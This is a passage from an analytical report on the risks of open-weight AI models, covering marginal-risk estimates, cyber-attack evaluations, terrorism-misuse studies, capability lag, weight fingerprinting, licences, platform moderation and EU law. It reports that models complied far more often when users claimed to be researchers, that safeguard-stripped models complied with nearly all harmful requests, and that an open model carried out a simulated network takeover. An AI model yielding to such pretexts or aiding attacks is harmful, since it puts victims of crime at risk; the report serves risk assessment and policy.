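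The larger difference is that they can get less help. A company in San Francisco that fine-tunes Qwen for English-speaking customers can download a public set of harmful requests, have an AI model judge the answers and get a rough result the same day. Sunbird had to find translators before it could measure whether its model understood the question.

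## How much extra risk removable safeguards create

Whether the diffusion-first strategy makes people less safe depends on how much harm a released model enables beyond what people could already do without it. The premises about modifiers and deployers could all be true even if that extra harm is small. For example, a model stripped of its safeguards that explains how to commit a fraud adds little risk if a web search turns up the same explanation, or if a closed model gives it to anyone who rephrases the question.

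### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this difference marginal risk. They define it as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search:

marginal risk = risk with the open model − risk without it

Nobody can measure either quantity directly, so they divide the estimate into six steps:

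1. Threat: name the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who that person is. A lone hacker and a state agency have very different resources.
2. Existing risk: establish how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. Existing defences: list what already limits the harm, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Added risk: look for evidence that open models let people do something that the existing risk and defences do not already account for.
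5. Ease of defending: ask how defences could adapt, including with the help of open models.
6. Uncertainty: state the assumptions, such as how fast models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. None of those six alone had shown an increase in risk, though that did not make them wrong. Several of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. But the steps come from ordinary computer-security practice, and critics of open release can use them too.

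The extra risk from a new open model depends heavily on what we assume people would have without it. In an invented example, 1,000 people attempt the same crime, and 20 succeed with the model's help.

| What they could use otherwise | Successes without the new model | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 5 | 15 |
| Web search and closed models | 12 | 8 |
| Web search, closed models and earlier open models | 18 | 2 |

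Two people could agree on every number here and still quote marginal risks of 15 and 2. The middle row also depends on how well closed models are protected. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, since its safeguards may fail. But the same reasoning can count against open developers, because an equally capable open model adds more risk as closed models get better at stopping criminals.

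The framework covers only deliberate misuse. Bad medical advice from a carelessly adapted model, for example, would need a separate analysis.

### A cyber case

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues examined the use of AI to find software flaws and judged the marginal risk low, because attackers had used automated tools for years, defenders could use the same tools, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. Models can now carry out whole attacks, so the threat to consider is a criminal who has got into one computer at a small company and tells an AI agent to take over the rest of the network.

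UK AISI and CAISI tested something close to this in their July 2026 evaluation of Kimi K3. Their test, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average. The most capable American models averaged 28.5, and GLM-5.2, the strongest open model a month earlier, averaged 11. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six and seven out of ten.

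A success rate of one in ten is more worrying than the average of 17 steps suggests, because an attacker who fails at one company can try another. If every attempt had an independent 10% chance, ten attempts would give about a 65% chance of at least one success. But ten runs are too few to measure the rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The network was also easier to attack than many real ones, because it had a deliberately planted way through, no defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone gives it access and tells it to.

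K3 was much weaker at the harder skill of turning a known flaw into a working attack. In tests on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never managed to run arbitrary code. The leading closed models did so for an average of 20.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports a similar result from a more detailed test. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, but never refused during ten tasks that required it to develop an attack and stated no such purpose. Removing the refusals from these models would therefore make them only slightly more useful for hacking. Most of the extra risk comes from publishing a capable model that nobody can monitor, whether or not anyone removes its safeguards.

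The institutes had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so an ordinary criminal can't simply rent a model that reaches step 28.5. That criminal may get more help from K3 than from a stronger closed model that blocks the attempt.

Evidence from real attacks is newer. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in September 2026 software makers were issuing fixes at a record rate, without a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that, as of 3 November, experts had still not seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws discovered. Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. These statements may be compatible, since attackers can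 use AI to exploit old flaws as well as newly discovered ones.

According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to publicly available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". This is direct evidence that criminals use open models. It is also evidence that some get access to closed models illegally, an option that would remain if open models disappeared. The NCSC did not publish what share of attacks used each. It added that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability, only more speed and persistence at a lower price. The added risk so far is mainly a larger number of familiar attacks.

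The NCSC thinks good security practice would prevent nearly every attack it has seen, and the current tools produce enough network activity to be easy to detect. But many organisations have neglected basic security for years, and AI shortens the time they have to catch up. When a software maker publishes the code for a security fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 report in which the open model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Even a company that installs updates promptly would be exposed until the update arrived.

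### A case of dangerous advice

The threat here is an untrained person who asks a chatbot for help preparing an attack. Such a person can already search the web. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024 which found that language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. They added that information may not be the main obstacle, and that defences may be stronger at later stages of an attack.

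Newer models contain more practical knowledge about biological risks. On a test of this knowledge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the best models came within five points of human experts' estimated score. By August 2025, then, releasing another open model of this quality added little to the available knowledge, although open models as a group may have added a good deal.

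Models differ more in how often they share that knowledge. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions much more often than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI scored whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

Tech Against Terrorism, a counter-terrorism organisation, compared models' answers with web search in a pilot study in July 2026. It collected nearly 2,500 responses from 23 open-weight and four closed models. The requests covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse on the organisation's list. Each was a single question, without follow-ups or jailbreaks, so a persistent user would probably have got more. The organisation ran equivalent automated web searches to gather what a competent person could have found in a similar time, then graded what the model's answer added.

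Around a third of the responses gave meaningful help beyond what the search produced. The models refused outright 57% of the time, and in another 15% of cases they warned that the request was dangerous and then answered anyway. They complied 17% of the time when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% of the time when the user claimed to be a researcher, although the technical request was the same. Anyone can make that claim, so users can get a good deal of dangerous advice without removing any safeguards.

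Two of the 27 models had been stripped of their safeguards, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Stripping makes the most difference on subjects where the original developer's safety training worked best. The 27 models as a whole refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with about two-thirds of those on subjects such as avoiding detection. If the stripped models complied about equally often on every subject, stripping would multiply compliance by four or five for explosives, but by at most one and a half for avoiding detection.

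Before modification, open models were not generally less safe than closed ones. Anthropic's closed Claude and the open Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese developer MiniMax close behind. The closed models' protections varied in strength, and some failed easily. A government that assumed closed models were safe and open ones dangerous would have misjudged several models in the pilot.

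The pilot assessed generated text but did not test whether an untrained person could act on it. A model stripped of its safeguards can also give wrong answers that sound confident. Tech Against Terrorism separately lists more than 30 real plots and attacks in which AI gave operational help. These involved at least 11 tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. The totals do not separate open models from closed ones or show how many of the attacks would have happened without AI.

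Defending against this threat is harder than blocking a hacker. When someone runs a model with its safeguards removed at home, no company can see the conversation and alert the police. The police would have to notice other signs, such as the purchase of materials or contact with other extremists.

### Sexual abuse imagery

The evidence of added harm is strongest for image generators. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They give no figures for how much of it exists.

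Kapoor and colleagues used a related misuse, sexual images of real people made without their consent, as their example of high marginal risk. Before open models, people had long made such images with Photoshop, and a Telegram bot had used older techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open models let people train a generator on one particular person that others could then use without any skill. The developer of a closed model can block such requests, but the guardrails on an open image model are easy to bypass.

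Defences are also weak, since many of these models run on a phone or laptop. Kapoor and colleagues saw more promise in stopping the distribution of the images and of models made specifically for this purpose. By contrast, they gave cyber misuse a low rating in the same year, so a single verdict on "open models" is of little use.

### What a capability lag does

The best open models have generally trailed the best closed ones. The capability lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open model that does about as well. The newest estimate of the lag for hacking, which Epoch AI gave on 16 October 2026, is six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model.

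AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so Epoch's higher figure does not necessarily mean that the gap has widened again. The lag also varies by subject. For general ability, Epoch found an average lag of four months for models released since January 2026.

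A single test is a poor guide to how far open models lag behind closed ones. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Zhipu, now called Z.ai, reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known software flaws, ahead of the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But GLM-5.3 was behind both on a test of building attacks from such flaws.

A lag limits added risk in two ways. First, and this is the one AISI emphasises, it gives defenders time to use the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses before criminals can download something similar. Second, criminals who can already misuse a closed model gain less from an equally capable open model released six months later. This second effect supports open release only to the extent that closed safeguards fail. If they work, the open model gives criminals their first chance to use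 that ability, and the lag has delayed the harm without reducing it.

Open models can become more dangerous even if they stay the same number of months behind closed ones. Suppose the best closed model scores 50 on a scale with no upper limit, this score rises by five points a month, and open models are always six months behind. The best open model then scores 20. A year later the scores are 110 and 80. If a certain kind of attack becomes practical at 60, closed models reach that level after two months and open models after eight, even though the gap stays at 30 points.

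A lag measured in months also doesn't show how much better the closed models are. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one general index, the same as a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then scored 60. When closed models improve quickly, a short lag can go with a large difference in ability, and open models are then due to make the same large jump soon afterwards.

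Closed models have just made such a jump. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two closed models solved the hardest simulated network AISI has built. The network had no planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). If open models stay six to seven months behind, people will be able to download one with similar ability by about the middle of 2027. AISI cautioned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the closed models' most recent jumps, so this could take longer.

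The lag also shows a weakness in judging each release separately. K3's weights came out only six weeks after GLM-5.2's, and K3 got six steps further in the simulated attack. A developer that compares its model with the last open one will usually find a small increase, but many small increases can take open models past a dangerous level without any single release appearing responsible.

### What openness is good for, and what withholding would cost

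Kapoor and colleagues point out that their framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it does not weigh the benefits. Those benefits are considerable, but some would remain if developers withheld only the few most capable models and kept publishing the rest.

Organisations could still keep most confidential work private, since tasks such as summarising patient notes or sorting contracts rarely require the strongest model. They could also still do most local adaptation, for which small models are often the practical choice. Organisations whose work is both confidential and exceptionally difficult would lose the most.

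Independent inspection would suffer more. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that closed models are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates models, compares them or studies their inner workings, because their developers disclose too little about them. These developers also retire old models, after which nobody can repeat experiments on them. Even AISI, which has privileged access to closed models, needs open weights for some of its safety research.

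Much of this work could continue on smaller models, where researchers learned how fragile refusals are. But some problems appear mainly in large models. Only the largest open models became misaligned in both runs of the insecure-code experiment described earlier, so a researcher limited to small ones might have missed the effect. Developers could give selected researchers the withheld weights, but they would then be choosing who inspects their models.

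Defensive security is the hardest benefit to judge, since it needs the same skills as attack. Open models are good at some defensive tasks. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tested models on work such as writing rules to detect suspicious activity. The best open and best closed models differed by at most 0.04 on every measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, though the typical closed model was still ahead on most measures. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model at its release, so a rule against publishing the strongest models might have kept it from Hugging Face.

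Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system which stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Dave Chismon of the NCSC likewise warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. For now, the critics' argument is stronger for slow-moving organisations, but this could change if automated defences mature.

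Selective access could preserve some of the defensive benefit. In August, Zhipu delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks while it strengthened its safety controls, and gave selected security partners access to the model in controlled environments. This gives them a head start, but two weeks is only about 7% of a six-and-a-half-month lag. Ordinary companies would need a much longer delay to repair their systems.

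Competition would probably suffer the most. One developer estimated that an hour of AI-assisted coding cost about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Older open models would still keep down the price of routine work, but closed developers could charge more for difficult work if nobody published a comparably capable model. A company with a diffusion-first strategy would lose much of its appeal to customers who want both low prices and high ability.

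Openness also reduces dependence on a few firms, though less than its advocates often suggest. Kapoor and colleagues value it partly because it lets more people decide what a model should and should not do, and because varied models are less likely to fail in the same way. Yet a great many derivatives are built on one company's Qwen models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers who build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws. Open release also does little to reduce the concentration of chipmaking. If developers withheld the strongest models, people could keep using the open models they already have, which no supplier can cut off, but they would depend on a few companies for anything better. Poorer countries would have the least influence over those companies.

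Withholding a model would achieve little unless every developer with a comparable one did the same, since a single release is enough to make the ability widely available. It may also come too late for some threats. Lawfare argues that open models are already extremely useful for organising various kinds of cyberattack. Withholding would also do little about sexual abuse imagery or the many chatbots with safeguards removed that run on a laptop, because those depend on small models that are already public.

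## Tracking modified models and the role of hosting platforms

Premise 5 of the argument is that when modifiers and deployers neglect safety, nobody else reliably checks. Checking a derivative requires knowing which model it came from and what the modifier changed. If researchers find a flaw in one version of Qwen, for example, they must be able to identify its derivatives to warn the people running them. A model's history also determines which earlier test results still apply to it, and a deployer may need a copy of the original to restore refusals lost during modification.

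### What the records show

Hugging Face keeps this history in the metadata of the model card, the page that describes a model. An uploader can name the parent and state whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a compressed copy or a merge. Naming a parent is optional, and nobody verifies the answer. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Horwitz and colleagues in which more than 60% of models on the platform documented no parent. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found usable ancestry records for 29% of models in February 2026 (750,495 of 2,556,240).

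Some of the other 71% are models trained from scratch, not undocumented derivatives. Uploaders can also make false declarations. In June 2024, outsiders showed that the makers of Llama3-V had largely copied another project's model. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, such discoveries have depended on someone with the right skills happening to spend a weekend on the problem.

Existing records mostly show wide, shallow family trees of models. The fine-tuning records that Laufer and colleagues examined contain 191,072 parent–child pairs and almost 120 million pairs of siblings, but only 40,922 chains of grandparent, parent and child. A few lines of descent run to nearly 40 generations. Long lines are hard to trace because one missing record breaks them. If nine in ten modifiers named their parent model, a chain of ten links would be complete only about 35% of the time.

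### Weight fingerprints

When there is no record of which model another was built from, the parent can often be identified from the weights. Training starts from random numbers, so developers who train the same design separately end up with unrelated weights, while fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. Bin Adil and Aamir's free tool, modelDNA, uses this difference to look for a model's parent among 37 well-known base models. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it reads 100 to 300 MB instead of the full 15 GB and takes about two minutes.

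The tool combines four statistics from earlier research, because each survives different changes.

| Statistic | Changes it survives |
|---|---|
| A sample of individual weights | Ordinary fine-tuning |
| How widely the weights vary in each layer | Fine-tuning, continued pretraining, adding an adapter to the weights |
| The model's short lists of scaling factors and offsets | Heavy further training |
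| Singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts in its main directions | Reordering or rotating the weights |

For the first statistic, modelDNA reads 32 blocks of 16,384 weights from each large matrix. It chooses the blocks by the matrix's role, layer and size, so it reads the same positions in any two models of the same shape. It then treats the two samples as long lists of numbers, x and y, and calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

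cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The result is close to 1 if one model came from the other and close to 0 if developers trained them separately. Compression makes little difference. A copy of Mistral 7B compressed to about 4 bits per weight scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation of copying worse than a missed match. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B on the second statistic. Huawei denied building on Qwen, and people argued about the number for days until somebody compared it with the scores of unrelated models, which run from roughly 0.3 to 0.7. modelDNA therefore shows that comparison beside every score. It turns the four statistics into a probability, reports a match only at 0.9 or above, and labels anything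 between 0.5 and 0.9 as suggestive. If it can't calculate a statistic, it substitutes the average for unrelated models, so missing evidence doesn't count towards a match.

In a test on 13 derivatives with well-documented origins, the tool picked the right parent every time. It also found no match in any of 107 pairs from different families. The lowest match probability for a true pair was 0.94, and the highest for a false pair was 0.66. These results are good, but the test was small. If the real rate of false matches were 1%, a test on 107 pairs would still find no false matches about a third of the time. If errors were independent, checking models against 37 candidates at that rate could give a false match for about 31% of those with no relative on the list.

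The tool misses some modified models. It found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developer had extended an existing model from 32 layers to 48. Someone who deliberately reorders or rotates the weights can make the first three statistics fail, and researchers have published attacks on other fingerprints once thought robust. No comparison of weights can detect distillation, because the student model doesn't inherit the teacher's weights.

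A merged model has several parents, and the samples can show how much each contributed. Because a merge is roughly a weighted average of its parents, its sample is roughly the same weighted average of theirs. If x₀ is the sample from the parents' shared ancestor, x₁ and x₂ are the samples from two parents, and y is the sample from the merged model, then

y − x₀ ≈ α₁(x₁ − x₀) + α₂(x₂ − x₀)

The tool subtracts the ancestor, x₀, because the parents are nearly identical and can be distinguished only by their differences from it. It then finds the proportions α that fit best. The maker of Monarch-7B published its recipe as 36%, 34% and 30% of three models, and the tool estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. But the user must supply the list of possible parents, and an incomplete list produces misleading proportions.

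### Telling parent from child

Cosine similarity is the same in either order, so it can show that two models are related but not which came first. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, September 2026) presents a way to determine the order using a third related model.

Suppose two modifiers fine-tune the same parent, P, into A and B for different purposes. Because there are so many weights to change, the two sets of changes are usually almost at right angles. In two dimensions, P could be at (0, 0), A at (1, 0) and B at (0, 1). The directions from P to A and B are 90° apart, with a cosine of 0, but the directions from A to P and B are only 45° apart, with a cosine of 0.71, because both involve undoing A's changes. An auditor using B to decide whether P or A is the parent would therefore pick P, which has the lower cosine.

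More generally, let ρ be the cosine between the two children's changes, and λ the size of A's change divided by the size of B's. Then

cosine at P = ρ

cosine at A = (λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ)

The rule gives the right answer when ρ is less than λ/2. It can fail if A changed much less than B, or if both children learned similar things.

On 176 language models from 16 families, the method chose correctly in 95.3% of decisions when it used one extra related model, compared with 76.9% and 74.4% for two earlier methods. Averaging over every available relative raised its accuracy to 99.4%. However, Li and colleagues took the correct answers from Hugging Face's records, so they tested the method on models with declared origins, which need it least. They did not test models whose makers had tried to hide their origin. The auditor must also know beforehand which models belong to the same family.

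### Ancestry and safety

A complete record of which models were derived from which would not show whether a derivative is safe. modelDNA classified one fine-tuned version of Llama 2 as a compressed copy because its sampled weights had a cosine similarity of 0.9998 to the original's. A few weight updates can undo a model's refusals, so a derivative could probably lose them and still look almost identical to its parent. Models derived from the same parent can also differ widely, as Han and Takahashi's eight variants of Llama 3.2 did.

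A model's ancestry is more useful for deciding what to test. An auditor who knows that a model descends from Qwen can ask it about Chinese politics. If a merged model has a parent with its safeguards removed, the auditor has good reason to test refusals first.

### Model cards and safety cards

People who modify a model may name its parent without explaining what they changed. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card is on average about twice as long as the card of a model derived from it, and that about 30% of derived models' cards contain wording that marks them as automatically generated.

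Cards for popular models are more complete, but often vague about safety. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 376 included some safety information, though that count relied on keywords and is weak evidence of quality. Many safety sections warn that a model may produce harmful content without explaining what the developer tested or when the safeguards failed. Within the 500, download numbers explained less than 1% of the variation in how much the cards covered, so user demand apparently doesn't produce better documentation.

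Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that would list the models a derivative came from, including any whose output helped train it, and identify which of them shaped its safety training. The card would also report how the model behaved under realistic attempts at misuse. The researchers leave automatic inheritance to future work, in which a platform could attach signed, machine-readable records to each new derivative.

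If a modified model inherits its parent's model card, the test results on the card may no longer be accurate. The card would need to mark which results the latest change has put in doubt. These should include refusal results after any fine-tuning, even on harmless data, and almost all results after a merge. A statement about what the original developer filtered out of the pretraining data would remain true, but someone modifying the model might since have taught it the missing material.

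Developers would still write their own cards, and they have a motive to make their models look good. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest outside audits and checks by platforms. They also concede that compulsory disclosure to consumers, such as privacy notices, often fails, but they expect technically skilled readers to make better use of it. Safety cards would do little about people who remove models' safeguards to commit crimes, but they would help a small team that wants a safe model and lacks the resources to repeat every test. Such teams mostly depend on voluntary documentation because disclosure laws concentrate on the most powerful models.

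### What licences require

A licence could require modifiers to keep safeguards or pass on a safety card, but the most common ones don't. Of the 500 models Chae and colleagues examined, 223 use the Apache 2.0 licence and 63 the MIT licence. Both let anyone use, modify, share and sell a model for any purpose, as long as they keep certain notices when they share it. Apache 2.0 also requires modifiers to mark the files they changed. Neither licence requires anyone to preserve refusals, retest the model or report harm.

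A developer can publish a separate usage policy, but it may have no legal force. Alibaba has one for Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache 2.0 grants such broad rights that it leaves no room for added restrictions. They also argue that American courts are generally sceptical of terms that users could find only by following a link.

About a fifth of the 500 models come with restrictions on use. Meta's Llama licence includes a list of forbidden uses, as do the "responsible AI licences" written for models such as BLOOM. Google listed Gemma's forbidden uses in a separate policy, which the model cards mention. The Gemma licence that Laufer and colleagues studied also required anyone who shared a derivative to pass on the agreement. Forbidden uses differ between developers, so a modifier who merges models under several licences may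 have to reconcile conflicting lists.

Putting restrictions into the licence gives them a stronger legal basis, but many people ignore them. Laufer and colleagues found that the licence changed in 15% of 320,065 parent–child links, mostly towards fewer restrictions. Derivatives of Gemma that changed licence most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 52 web applications built on models without safeguards, 25 of which broke a licence restricting commercial use. A developer can rarely detect such breaches on other people's machines. It also isn't settled whether copyright covers model weights, since copyright normally requires a human author.

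### What platforms can do

Hugging Face can see what people upload, which gives it more practical power than most licensors. The *Hugging Face Content Policy*, as copied by the tracking service ConductAtlas and current as of 21 October 2026, bans sexual material involving minors and restricts content that attempts to generate malicious code. Uploaders must take steps beforehand to minimise the risk that a model could generate sexual material involving minors or pro-terrorist content. According to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face can respond to a breach by asking for changes, leaving a model out of its rankings, labelling it "Not for All Audiences", removing it or closing the account. It can also act case by case against content that the policy doesn't list.

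It is not clear how these rules apply to a general chatbot without refusals, which will write malware on request but has many other uses. Lin and colleagues consider publishing one a breach. In practice, Hugging Face mostly waits for complaints, and people who deliberately download such a model are unlikely to report it. To report a model, a user chooses a reason and describes the problem, which opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*.

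Enforcement has been uneven. In 2025, a journalist sent Hugging Face links to models for making sexual deepfakes, and the company removed only some of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. In November 2026, Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* reported that the platform had taken down one model marketed for cyberattacks. In July, the platform had hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that their safeguards had been removed.

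Hugging Face has more control over apps that run on its own servers, because it can filter what they produce. Its policy bans sexual images made without consent, but AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* found evidence of filtering in only 3% of the image-editing apps it examined on the platform in mid-2026. Sexual requests made up 73% of those AI Forensics monitored. This is stronger evidence of weak moderation than the number of stripped models, because the policy plainly forbids the images and the platform could block them without deleting any weights.

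### The 2025 flagging study

Lin and colleagues made the best-known estimate of how many models without safeguards are labeled on Hugging Face. They started with 17,104 models found by searching for "uncensored" and similar terms, or for the names of popular models, then trained a classifier on the models' descriptions and ancestry. By July 2025, it had identified 11,598 models as lacking safeguards, of which 1,916 (16.5%) had the "Not for All Audiences" label.

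The classifier was right 98.9% of the time on models whose status the researchers already knew, compared with 74.2% for a keyword search. Ancestry records could therefore help a platform find modified models without waiting for reports. The researchers also tested a sample of 84 modified models, which complied with 69% of harmful requests on average, compared with 23% for a group of models with safeguards.

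However, the 11,598 models include 8,647 compressed copies and some pretrained models that never had safety training, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, the most downloaded of all. The total is therefore not a count of models from which somebody removed safeguards. The classifier also made mistakes, at one point marking Meta's safety-trained Llama 3.2 1B as uncensored because its description contained a warning about risks.

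The 16.5% is therefore a poor measure of how well Hugging Face enforces its rules. A plain pretrained model may not need a label, and the count would miss any models the platform had already deleted. Uploaders can also add the label themselves, so some of the 1,916 labels may not be the result of enforcement. The figure does show that someone looking for a model without safeguards would usually find no warning on its page.

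### Moderation and lawful use

Stricter platform rules would also affect many people who are doing nothing wrong. Lin and colleagues found 229 applications on GitHub that used models without safeguards, and classed only 14 as malicious. Those 14 offered role-play or stories with sexual or otherwise offensive content, and one imitated Hitler. The 52 web applications were more troubling because ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. Thirty-seven offered the same kind of role-play as the GitHub applications, much of which may be lawful if it involves only adults. Safety researchers also need models without safeguards for tests.

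Removal makes most sense for models whose makers advertise them for crime, or that exist to produce sexual images of children or of real people without their consent. Even then, users can post copies elsewhere. When the model-sharing site Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, its users moved thousands of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. For a general-purpose stripped model, a label and a lower place in search results would barely inconvenience researchers and would make the model harder to find by accident. The platform could also require people to log in and accept conditions before downloading the most capable ones, as Sunbird does for Sunflower. That would discourage casual misuse, though a determined criminal could lie.

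Platform rules do not apply to a model if someone removes its safeguards at home and never uploads it. Finding such models would require searching private computers, most of which belong to people with lawful purposes. Moderation can do more about users who depend on others to publish models with the safeguards removed.

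## Legal responsibility for modified models

The law might still require someone to check a modified model when licences and platform rules do not. It can give companies duties in advance, such as testing or documentation, that a regulator enforces. It can also make a company pay compensation after an accident, which gives other companies a reason to take care. Few lawmakers have written either kind of rule with modified models in mind, so it is often unclear whether the original developer, the modifier, the host or the deployer is legally responsible for the harm.

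In a hypothetical case, a start-up in India fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 100 million tokens of medical text and publishes the result for free. An American company hosts it. A clinic in Kenya builds a chatbot on the hosted model, puts its own name on the product and invites patients to ask questions. The fine-tuning has made the model less cautious, but nobody retests it. A patient follows the chatbot's advice, takes a dangerous dose and suffers serious harm.

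### Developers' duties in the European Union

If the clinic were in Germany, the EU's AI Act would apply. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are, and also foreign providers and deployers of AI systems whose output is used in the EU. A model's provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, even free of charge. Uploading a model to a public repository counts as placing it on the market, and the provider is the developer that uploaded it, not the repository. Alibaba, rather than Hugging Face, is therefore responsible for Qwen.

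The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the official text as of July 2026, lists four main duties for model providers. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

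Providers of free and open-source models need only the copyright policy and the training summary, but this exemption covers fewer models than the everyday use of "open source" suggests. According to the European Commission (2025), a licence does not qualify if it requires separate commercial licences for particular uses, or extra licensing above a certain number of users. Charging for use above a certain scale also rules out the exemption, because it counts as making money from the model.

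Kimi K3 would very probably fail this test, because Moonshot requires larger companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement. Alibaba may have the same problem. Webster (2026) reports in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Alibaba resumed publishing the weights of its largest models with Qwen 3.8, but followed Moonshot in seeking a share of outside hosts' revenue. Safety terms are less of an obstacle, because a developer can keep the exemption while forbidding uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, as long as the restriction is proportionate and doesn't discriminate. EU law therefore doesn't stop developers from putting more safety conditions in their licences than Apache 2.0 contains.

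The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can designate other models. The provider must then test the model against attack, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply whether or not the weights are public, as the Commission's *General FAQ* confirms.

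A developer can avoid the EU AI Act by clearly prohibiting the distribution and use of its model in the EU. If another company builds the model into a product for the EU anyway, the Commission regards that company as the model's provider. A small German firm could therefore have to publish a summary of training data it has never seen.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to make those models comply. This later deadline covers Alibaba's Qwen3, released in April 2025, but not Moonshot's K3, released in July 2026.

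### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the result. The Commission proposed an answer in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July 2025. A modifier becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of this, the Commission uses the amount of computation:

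training compute for the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

At the earlier rate of six operations per parameter for each token, training the original model in the invented case on 36 trillion tokens took about

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) = 1.73 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a sixth of the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. A third of it is 5.76 × 10²³. The start-up's fine-tuning took

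6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

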